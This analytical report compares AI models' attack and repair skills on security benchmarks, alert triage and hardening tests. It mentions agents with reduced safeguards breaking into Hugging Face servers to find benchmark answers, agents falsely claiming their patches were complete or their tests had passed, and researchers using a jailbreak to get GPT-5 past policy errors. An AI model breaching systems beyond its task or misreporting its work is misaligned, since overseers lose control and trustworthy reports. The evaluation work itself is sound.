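Here D is the number of flaws the system repaired, A is the number it attacked successfully, and n is the total number of flaws. Δ depends only on the flaws where the system succeeded at one task and failed at the other, because a flaw on which it succeeded at both adds one to both D and A, and a flaw on which it failed at both adds to neither. If c flaws were repaired but not successfully attacked, and b were successfully attacked but not repaired, then Δ = (c − b)/n.

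For GPT-5.5, this gives (178 − 201)/209 = −0.110, or −11.0 percentage points. The last column shows 95% intervals, which allow for similarities between flaws from the same project.

| System | Attacks | Repairs | Δ, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

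The first two systems attacked more flaws than they repaired, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have repaired more than it attacked, though the interval for the difference includes zero.

A defender comparing Δ might choose GPT-5.3-Codex over GPT-5.5, even though it repaired three fewer flaws in the same harness. Its Δ is 17.7 points higher only because it is worse at attack. It succeeded at 40 fewer attacks, which raised its Δ by 19.1 points relative to GPT-5.5's, while the three fewer repairs lowered it by 1.4 points. A system that repaired one flaw and could attack none would also have a positive Δ.

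The choice becomes clearer if the attacker stays the same and only the defender changes. Suppose the attacker is GPT-5.5, which failed on only eight of the 209 flaws. If GPT-5.3-Codex defends, 34 flaws stay open, and GPT-5.5 can attack at least 26 of them, since it failed on at most eight of them. If GPT-5.5 also defends, 31 stay open and it can attack at least 23. If Claude Opus 4.7 defends, 89 stay open and GPT-5.5 can attack at least 81. GPT-5.5 is about as good a defender as GPT-5.3-Codex, and perhaps slightly better, even though its Δ is 17.7 points lower.

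These attacks and repairs were also fairly basic. An attack passed if its input reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, and a repair passed if the patched program compiled and no longer showed those signs. In this part of the study, Heldt and colleagues did not require the patched program to keep its features. Le and colleagues found that, for their own set of bugs, about a third of the patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests. A stricter check would probably have lowered all three repair scores and moved every Δ toward attack.

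Results differ between types of flaw, which the totals do not show. Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. Of 30 errors that write data outside the permitted area of memory, GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 23 and repaired 29. Some other categories contain only one to five flaws, too few to support any conclusion. An AI model assigned the categories, and no second model checked them for 121 of the 209 flaws.

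### Vulnerabilities with no published answer

All 209 of these flaws are public, so their fixes may have been in the models' training data. A newer risk is that agents will go looking for the answers during a test. Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. The researchers therefore built five more test environments whose solutions nobody had published. Four involve flaws they had investigated themselves, including some still-unpatched ones they had reported privately to the developers. The fifth uses a protocol they altered for the test.

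Seven systems took part. Attacks and repairs could earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. In this experiment, a repair also had to preserve the program's normal functions.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
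| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The average difference of −0.164 describes none of the environments well. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for repairing flaws that some systems could at least partly exploit, which is more informative than the average. If real software contains many such flaws, attackers could benefit from AI well before defenders do. The study can't show how common these flaws are, because the researchers picked software that they knew well and could check.

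As with the public flaws, a positive difference often came from weak attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most defensive result, a difference of +0.172, with a repair score of 0.217 and an attack score of only 0.044. Claude Opus 5 had the same repair score but a difference of −0.383, because it scored 0.600 on attack. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest repair score of the seven systems, at 0.315. Its difference was −0.278, so it ranks only fourth by that measure.

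In a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair scored higher than attack, by 0.596 in one environment and 0.204 in another. In the first environment, six systems averaged 0.750 for repair and zero for attack on tasks where a program used a weak cryptographic method. This may be because a defender can often replace a weak method with a standard one, while an attacker has to work out how to break it. The type of flaw can therefore change whether attack or repair scores higher, even for similar systems.

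A further experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across 15 matched pairs of attack and repair runs, repair led by 0.067 on average. In environment A, all three repairs earned full marks and all three attacks scored zero. Without those three pairs, attack leads by 0.167, so which side leads overall depends on one program.

The researchers also tested two ways of helping the defenders. In the main comparison, telling agents where in the code to look raised the average repair score by 0.11 to 0.19 in environments A, B and D1, and had no effect in C and D0. With GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of hint improved one of nine repairs and left the rest unchanged. The researchers also gave the agent structured instructions for reviewing its own work, instead of a general request to check it. This improved one of nine repairs, from 0 to 0.833. Neither kind of help was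 apparently enough for the hard repairs.

### Patches that face another attack

A patch that blocks one exploit may leave the code open to others. Heldt and colleagues found 524 test records in which the original exploit had stopped working and at least one other exploit was then tried on the same code. A grader that replayed only the original exploit would have passed all 524, but another exploit worked in 92 of them (17.6%). This is not the failure rate of finished patches, because some of the records concern unfinished patches and many come from the same working session.

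Attackers won 115 of 117 rounds in the study's continuing contests, in which a defending agent changed the program and an attacking agent then responded. The attacker could read the patch, as attackers of open-source software can, and the original exploit where available. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model requested for these contests.

The attacker's 115 wins may not all have come from finding a way around a patch. The defender won a round only if its program compiled, resisted attack and kept its functions. The attacker therefore won without doing anything if the patch broke the program, and it also won if the patch had never stopped the first exploit. The researchers examined only five selected rounds closely enough to establish what had happened. In one of them, a test confirmed that the patch blocked the original exploit, the attacker read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack.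 That attack did bypass the patch, but nobody knows how many of the other wins did.

The 117 rounds are also not independent trials, because the agents continued in the same sessions with the same evolving code. One misunderstanding by a defender could therefore lose many rounds in a row. Environment A accounts for 49 of the rounds and both of the defender's wins. The result still reflects badly on the defender, which almost never produced a patch that met all the requirements, but it is much weaker evidence about the attacker's skill.

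Agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In a sample of records from the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, but 9 of these earned less than full marks. In the cryptographic tasks, one claim out of five was false in this sense. One agent reported that its tests had passed, although its patch had broken a feature and scored zero. The researchers found no proof of deliberate deception. Even so, an organization that lets an agent decide when a flaw is closed may leave it open, and it can't rely on the agent's claims to choose the sound patch among several attempts.

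The researchers tested one of their graders by running 41 of its checks on several versions of a program, including one that did not work at all. Seven checks passed the broken version, though a separate check rejected it.

### What the difference leaves out

Heldt and colleagues warn that a negative Δ does not prove that AI favors attackers, because the two scores have no common scale. An attack on one of the 209 flaws succeeded if it reproduced the signs of an error, which is far less than taking control of a company's network. A repair succeeded if it made those signs disappear, which is not enough to protect everyone who runs the program.

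Δ also depends on the mixture of flaws. The 209 flaws all have a known way to trigger them, so a good enough attacker could score 100%, and GPT-5.5 nearly did. If the researchers added 100 flaws that GPT-5.5 could repair but not trigger, such as careless code behind a check that it can't get past, its repairs would rise to 278 and its attacks would stay at 201. Δ would then change from −11.0 to (278 − 201)/309, or +24.9 points, even though the model was the same.

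An agent's lead in repair over attack also depends on how much help the researchers give the attacker. In *BountyBench*, Codex CLI with o3-high patched 90% of the flaws. It exploited 47.5% when it had the bug report, but found and exploited only 12.5% without any description. Its lead in repair is therefore 42.5 points with the report and 77.5 points without it. Neither figure is the single correct one, because the two tests represent different attackers. With the report, the agent is like an attacker who has read a public warning about a flaw, and without it, the agent is like one who starts from nothing.

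Even a fair comparison of attack and repair on single flaws would not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. Defenders learn more from the attack and repair success rates themselves, a list of the flaws that a system can attack but not repair, and the results of different defenders against the same attacker. The difference between the two rates is most useful for finding weak spots, such as the use-after-free errors that Claude Opus 4.7 could always attack but often failed to fix.

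### Attack tests with no defender

Government tests of attack skill have produced more alarming numbers than any of these experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger.

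GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

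The result is strong evidence of attack skill, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the institute's cautions about it. The range had automatic security controls but no team to watch for the intruder and respond, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

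The longer an attack takes, the more a defender might matter. An attack that takes 15 hours would have failed in all the 15-minute matches. On a real network, those 15 hours would give an attentive security team time to notice the intruder and cut it off, but they would not help a team that ignores its alerts. Zero Energy could not distinguish between these two teams.

Earlier ranges were even more favorable to attackers. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute has been building harder tests with active defenses.

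In experiments where AI both attacks and defends, evaluators could run the same attacker on the same network with and without an AI defender, and count how many attacks the defender stops. They would then not need to subtract scores for two different tasks. But the defensive score would depend on the attacker's skill, as it does when graders search for variants of an exploit, so evaluators would need access to a model that can carry out the strongest attacks.

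## Tests of alert triage, incident investigation and configuration hardening

Evaluators can use recordings of real attacks to test a defender without a strong attacking model. Somebody breaks into a test network once, monitoring software logs the activity, and researchers can then give the same logs to any number of models. Each model searches the logs with database queries or command-line tools and submits its findings, which a grader compares with an answer key describing what the attackers did. But the intruder in a recording can't react, so these tests don't show whether a defender would have stopped the attack in time.

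In some tests the model answers specific questions about an incident, in some it judges an alert, and in others it receives only the logs. The best scores range from over 90% to under 5%, and much of that range comes from these differences in what the model is given.

### The same budget for attack and investigation

Kassianik and colleagues argue that extra money helps attackers more than it helps investigators. When they raised the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its score on the Cybench attack challenges rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 on the Boss of the SOC log questions increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls.

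These two steps are not equivalent. For the attack score, the researchers recalculated the result from one set of attempts with an earlier cutoff. For the investigation score, they made two separate runs, which can differ by chance. In the more expensive run, 14 of the 93 attempts reached a limit of 250 messages, which may have kept them from using the extra money.

The 80-cent cutoff, which the researchers applied to both kinds of test, allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how much each model's score rose without it, in percentage points and as a share of the points the model had missed under the cutoff.

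| Model | Gain on attack | Share of missing attack score | Gain on investigation | Share of missing investigation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 42% | 2.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 43% | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 31% | 6.9 | 27% |

GPT-5.5 gained more points on investigation than on attack, but it had little left to gain on attack because it had already solved more than 91% of those challenges for under 80 cents each. Opus 4.8 likewise had little left to gain on the investigation questions. As a share of the points still available, extra spending helped GPT-5.5 about equally on both tasks and helped Opus somewhat more on attack. Only DeepSeek's results clearly fit the researchers' conclusion.

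Better evidence supports the claim that the quality of searches matters more than their number. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the investigation points with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash needed 4,450 to earn 73.0%. Opus may have needed fewer searches partly because it had memorized some answers, but Claude Fable 5 had memorized few and still scored 88.4% with only 309 calls.

Fable scored zero on the attack challenges because of its refusals, so the score doesn't measure its ability. A provider's policy can make a capable model look nearly harmless on such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused 106 of 117 attack attempts and scored 9.4%. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it scored 87.2%.

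Over the same period, the investigation scores of all three GPT-5.6 models fell by 12 to 15 points. Kassianik and colleagues don't explain the drop, and they caution that the dates and the provider's systems may have differed, not just the account's status. The drop is about as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on these questions, so a single run is weak evidence for ranking models this close together.

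### Answers from memory

To check for memorized answers, the researchers gave six models the questions without the logs and tools. Each model got the questions twice, once with the earlier answers that the full test supplies for 23 of the 31 questions, and once without those answers. The last column of the table divides the gain from the logs by the largest possible gain. GPT-5.5, for example, gained 18.9 points of a possible 37.9.

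| Model | With logs | No logs, earlier answers supplied | No logs, question only | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 50% |

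Terra and Sol have almost the same score with logs, but Sol could have earned most of its points without them. Opus drops from first place to fourth when the ranking uses the last column. That column is only a rough guide, because the questions a model can't answer from memory may be harder than the rest. All six models scored higher with the logs, and four recovered at least three quarters of the points they would otherwise have missed.

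### Hunting without questions

A test question can reveal part of the answer. For example, asking which address carried out a port scan reveals that a scan took place. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) avoid this in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* by giving the agent no questions. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to submit the exact time of every malicious event. The researchers combined recordings of 105 real attack procedures into 26 campaigns, then shifted the times and disguised the names so that a model would not recognize the attacks.

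Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models in the paper, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the evidence for every tactic. Tactics are attackers' aims, such as getting in or avoiding detection, as listed in a public catalogue called ATT&CK. Opus reached that level on 5 of the 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

Simbian, the security company that built the benchmark, announced results for 11 models in April 2026, and none passed. Opus 4.6 again did best, and the company says the model detected 46% of the evidence per tactic on average. But Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that the same model found only 4.49% of the flags, which are the individual malicious events.

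These two figures must measure different things. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Opus scored 63% on its strongest tactic and 25% on collection, the gathering of data to steal. If those scores were shares of events flagged, Opus could hardly have flagged less than 5% of the total. The 46% probably measures how many steps of the attack the model noticed, where flagging any one of the many log entries a step left counts as noticing it. That measure may matter more to a security team, because one suspicious entry is enough to start an investigation and an analyst rarely needs the time of every record an intruder caused.

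The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are shared patterns for spotting suspicious log entries. A conventional program running the same rules would presumably find most of the answers, so the benchmark mainly shows how badly models do without tools that security teams already have.

Simbian sells a harness for this work and uses the failures to argue that customers need one. It says it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks but doesn't describe how it measured this. It also concludes that models are worse at defense than at attack, although the benchmark has no attack tasks.

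The results still show a weakness. According to Jacobs, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2% of the events and often stopped searching early, as if they had finished. Spending more helped only a little. According to Black Hat MEA, a hunt cost $17.98 with Opus and $0.19 with Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many events. All these models are at least eight months old, and newer ones may hunt better.

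### What the questions contribute

A third benchmark helps to explain why models can answer an expert's questions about an attack but fail to find attacks unaided. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, which has 25 incidents and 229 questions adapted from online exercises for junior analysts. The agent examines copies of a computer's memory, recorded network traffic, malicious files and phishing emails. The researchers rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, they ask whether there is any evidence of a port scan and, if so, where it came from, instead of asking who carried it out.

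Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.7% of an incident's questions correctly on average, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and answered every question correctly in only 5. Many failures followed from an earlier one. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious document from the network traffic can't answer any questions about what the document does.

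GPT-5 gave up on only 0.44% of these questions, although it often stopped early in Simbian's hunts. An unanswered question is a sign that there is more to find, and the agent has no such sign in an open-ended hunt. The agent also normally received the questions one at a time. When Jajodia and colleagues supplied them all at once, GPT-5's scores fell by 11 to 15 points in each of the four kinds of incident, even though the evidence and questions were the same. This is the most direct evidence that guidance raises scores. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also reports that models do better when they follow a fixed sequence of analytical steps than when they choose their own approach.

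Memorized solutions probably don't explain the high scores on SIABench. GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions on four newer exercises, published after its training data ended. GPT-5's scores may still overstate what an ordinary user would get, because the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make it finish some incidents that had at first triggered policy errors.

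*SecRespond*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the agent alerts for between 30% and 40% of the attackers' actions. The rest leave only traces on the disk. The 23 models tested scored 75.4% on average for detecting malicious files, processes and connections, but only 58.8% for detecting changes that let an intruder return after a restart, such as a hidden scheduled task. The models followed up the alerts but seldom searched the rest of the disk.

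Even so, the models found far more than conventional software did. A traditional scan scored 43.6% on the malicious files, processes and connections, and 2.1% on the hidden ways back in. A model that misses 40% of an intruder's hiding places would be a poor replacement for an expert, but it could be very useful to a company that has only the scanner.

### Deciding which alerts to pass on

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for alert triage. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through ordinary monitoring software and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. The agent receives one alert and must look up everything else itself.

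The researchers compared five common ways of organizing an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest agent, which read the alert, made up to three searches and then decided, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The most expensive used more than six times as much text as the simplest and dismissed 70.2%.

Two of the five methods have the agent check its own decision, and both made the results worse. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but overturned 132. In most of the first method's changes, the agent had no new evidence and only reinterpreted what it already had.

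Agents also treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One method, which alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found some. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. But most alerts are harmless, so dismissing one after an empty search is usually correct, and an agent that does this can look reliable until there is a real attack.

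Tsegai and colleagues designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these mistakes. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third makes the decision, and can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). Its reported precision implies about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts (1.2%). It cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the simplest method.

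But this sample was easy to sort for anyone who knew which detection rules to look for. Two rules, both triggered by a web server's error messages, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Its F1 would have been 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. Nobody would know this in advance on a new network, and web servers also produce such errors for harmless reasons. However, the researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have given it an advantage over the five standard methods.

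They then tried AIDA with the same instructions on a second recording, which had 337 alerts, about 20 of them real, and a wider range of attacks. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms. This test is smaller than the first but gives better evidence that the system works on more than one kind of network activity, although both recordings come from the same collection.

The three-agent design may not be necessary. On 300 of the original alerts, the first agent alone reached an F1 of 0.917 and the full system reached 0.952, a difference that chance could explain. The full system also used more than five times as much text. The clearest benefit came from having separate agents make the challenge and the final decision. When one agent did both, false alarms rose from one to nine.

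### Right verdicts and thin evidence

An agent can judge an alert correctly without investigating it, for instance by assuming that every alert about stolen passwords is real. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the investigation as well as the verdict. They work for Amazon Web Services and tested their own agent. They carried out attacks and harmless look-alikes in test cloud accounts, based on 129 patterns in the company's past incidents. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. For each case, security engineers listed the facts that a good investigator should find and marked those missing from the alert.

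The agent recognized 461 of the 475 attacks (97.1%) but also raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases (26.6%). It found 41.9% of the facts that were missing from the alert, so an analyst would still have to do much of the work, such as establishing what the intruder took and which accounts to close.

The real figures may be worse than these. The reported shares of new facts found for four kinds of incident were 41.9%, 35.7%, 25.2% and 18.0%, so the overall share can't also be 41.9%. If every real case counts equally, the average is about 34%. The breakdown for harmless cases similarly implies false alarms on about 31% of them, not 26.6%.

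Part of the shortfall came from gaps in the logs. The 18.0% figure was for cases in which somebody ran a malicious file, but the agent had only a log of commands sent to the cloud service, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine.

Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced human analysts recognize 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. Those estimates come from the company's day-to-day operations, where analysts work under time pressure on different cases, so we can't conclude from them that the agent is better than people at the same task.

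### When real attacks are rare

In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are real attacks, whereas almost all the alerts that real security teams see are false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues cite a study in which analysts received tens of thousands of alerts a day and only a negligible fraction were confirmed break-ins. Even if an agent misjudged the same share of real attacks and of false alarms as it did in the test, more of the attacks it reported to a real team would turn out to be false alarms.

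Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent catches 96% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless alerts. On average it will flag

0.96 × 10 = 9.6 real attacks

0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 harmless alerts

or about 110 alerts in total, of which about 10 are real. Only 9% of the alerts it flags are attacks. In general, if a share b of all alerts are real, the agent catches a share r of them, and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is

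P = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to the same agent, with r = 0.96 and f = 0.01 throughout.

| Share of alerts that are real | Where that share occurs | Share of flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | SIR-Bench | 99% |
| 50% | Most of SIABench's triage alerts | 99% |
| 18% | ALERT-BENCH | 95% |
| 0.1% | The team with 10,000 alerts | 9% |

F1 is misleading for the same reason. This agent's F1 would be 0.97 on a test in which half the alerts are real, but 0.16 at the company.

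An agent with 9% precision can still be very useful, because the team has to examine only 110 alerts instead of 10,000 and will usually miss none of the ten attacks. The team's workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. AIDA's rate of 1.2% would produce about 120 false alarms and the Amazon agent's 26.6% about 2,660, although the two agents catch nearly the same share of attacks.

Tests in which half the alerts are real measure the false alarm rate badly because they contain too few harmless alerts. In SIABench's separate set of triage tasks, 100 of the 135 alerts are split evenly between real and false. A model that dismisses all 50 harmless ones could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 5.8%, since a model with that rate would get through 50 alerts without a mistake about one time in twenty. For the team above, 5.8% means about 580 false alarms. To show with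 the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need the model to dismiss about 3,000 harmless alerts without a mistake.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations (2026)* includes a set of results from a laboratory network that covers only 3 malicious and 32 harmless cases. Three of the five models shown raised no false alarms and another raised seven. A test this small can separate a bad model from a good one, but it can't show whether any of the three is good enough for a busy security team.

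*HIDBench (2026)* uses recordings of computer activity in which attacks are very rare. On one recording, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 0.04% of the harmless items, yet 31% of everything it flagged was harmless. On another, its false alarm rate was just 0.001%, but it seems to have achieved this by flagging very little. The benchmark reports a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer. When attacks are rare,

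MCC ≈ √(P × R)

where P is again the share of flagged items that are real and R is the share of real items that the model flags. With P = 0.857 and an MCC of 0.283, R comes to about 9%. On the first recording it comes to about 52%. A report of the false alarm rate alone would have made the second result look better.

### Testing changes to settings

Hardening is difficult to test with recordings because the defender has to change something and the test has to show what happens afterwards. *SecRespond* partly tests hardening, because the agent's repair plan also has to correct unsafe settings, such as a database that accepts anyone without a password. For each problem, the judges award up to three points for finding and explaining it. They award up to two more for the remedy, depending on whether the proposed step is correct and whether the plan is complete.

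The 23 models averaged about 69% for finding unsafe settings and 55.3% for proposing remedies. A conventional scan found 20.7% of them. The models proposed better remedies for unsafe settings than for any other kind of problem, perhaps because changing a setting often takes one command, while cleaning up after an intruder takes many. Wang and colleagues found that agents typically suggested the obvious first step and omitted later ones, such as replacing leaked passwords or checking that the service still worked after the repair.

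The AI judges graded these plans by reading them, without anyone running the commands. A command that blocks outsiders from a database may also block the website that depends on it, and a reader can easily miss that. Many defenders in the Hack The Box matches broke a service on a live machine, and a written plan could contain commands that would do the same without losing points.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The three judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) were also among the 23 models, so each helped grade its own work. Opus 4.7, which came first, also refused to work on one of the ten machines, which had been attacked through a self-spreading malicious software package. The researchers left that machine out of the model's average. If they had counted the refusal as a failure, as *CWE-bench* does, the model's detection score would have dropped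 from 79.0% to 71.1%, below those of seven other models.

A full test of hardening would restore a copy of the machine, run the agent's commands, repeat the attack and check that ordinary users could still do their work. As in *CWE-bench*, the agent would pass only if the attack failed and the service still worked. The same design could cover cloud settings, access rules and the files companies use to set up servers automatically.

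The second half of the score would be harder to define than for patches, because the right setting depends on what the owner wants. Some of the harmless cases in SIR-Bench involve cloud resources that the owner had deliberately made public. On the benchmark's 75 harmless cases about settings, the Amazon agent raised a false alarm 17% of the time. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but an agent with permission to change the settings might take a public website offline. The test therefore has to tell the agent what each system is for, or include documents from which it can find out.

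Graders would often need little attack skill to check the first half. A grader can check whether strangers can still read a private storage folder by trying to download a file without logging in. Some weaknesses are less obvious. For example, an ordinary account may be able to take on a second role, which can change the permissions of a third role, which can read everything. No single setting in that chain looks dangerous, so a grader that tests each one separately would pass a system that an experienced intruder could take over.

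## Evidence from models trained with less offensive skill

If attack and defense depend on different skills, a developer should be able to train a model that repairs vulnerabilities well but exploits them badly. Zhuo and colleagues doubt this, because they think many attacks use the same reasoning about programs that repairs require. Anthropic has made three relevant training choices. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defensive work, tried to weaken the security skills of Claude Opus 4.7, and gave Claude Opus 5 no deliberate security training.

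### Sonnet 4.5: training for defense

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team trained Sonnet 4.5 to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favors attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

Attack scores rose anyway. With ten attempts per challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws from a short description, it succeeded on 66.7% of programs with 30 attempts at each, which cost about $45 per program. With as many attempts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a third of the projects.

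Sonnet 4.5's patching results were much less impressive. Anthropic gave it descriptions of the CyberGym flaws, along with information about what each program was doing when it crashed, and asked for patches. Claude compared these patches with the ones human developers had written and judged 15% to be equivalent. The true success rate is probably higher, since most flaws can be fixed in more than one way. Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand, but this could not reveal sound patches that Claude had rejected. They also gave no figure for an earlier model, so it is unclear from the 15% whether the defensive training helped.

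In a rough comparison from the study by Le and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 passed the maintainers' tests on only five more of the 112 bugs than Sonnet 4.0 did. That gain is small for a model whose developers had made patching a priority, and it could be due to chance. The choice of training tasks may be part of the reason the gain was small. Practice at finding flaws and probing systems should improve a model's results in attack contests even if nobody teaches it to write exploits.

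### Opus 4.7: weakening security skills

When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This means reducing them relative to the model's other abilities, not reducing offensive skill relative to defensive skill, so defensive skill may also have fallen if the effort worked.

Other researchers' tests don't settle whether Anthropic's measures reduced Opus 4.7's offensive skill without also reducing its defensive skill. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, Opus 4.7's balance of skills favored defense less than either OpenAI model's did, but the study tested basic attacks, which are weak evidence of how well a model writes full exploits. On the bugs that Le and colleagues collected, Opus 4.7 passed the maintainers' tests more often than Sonnet 4.5, so the measures evidently did not cancel out the general progress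 between the two models. Nobody can say how much defensive skill the measures removed, if any, unless they test a version of Opus 4.7 made without them.

### Opus 5: leaving out security training

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's security skills probably come from general improvement. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training on offensive tasks, but the card's wording covers defensive tasks too. Opus 5 is therefore not quite an example of a model trained to defend but not attack, since it had no deliberate training in either.

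Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a model it had released only to selected organizations, on several tests. Three of them measure how far a model gets toward a working exploit:

- OSS-Fuzz uses about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about what is wrong, and must find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. A crash that reveals a memory error earns 0.2, and taking control of what the program runs next earns 1.0.
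- Firefox 147 starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found in the browser. The model has to turn one of them into an exploit that copies a secret file. There are 250 trials, and the browser's sandbox is absent.
- ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the patch for each flaw and can earn up to 16 flags for successive steps toward running its own code.

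The table includes Opus 4.8 (the previous Opus model) and Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic later published results on the same tests. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' external safeguards switched off.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 17 targets |
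| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | at least 98.0% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, average flags with encouragement | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

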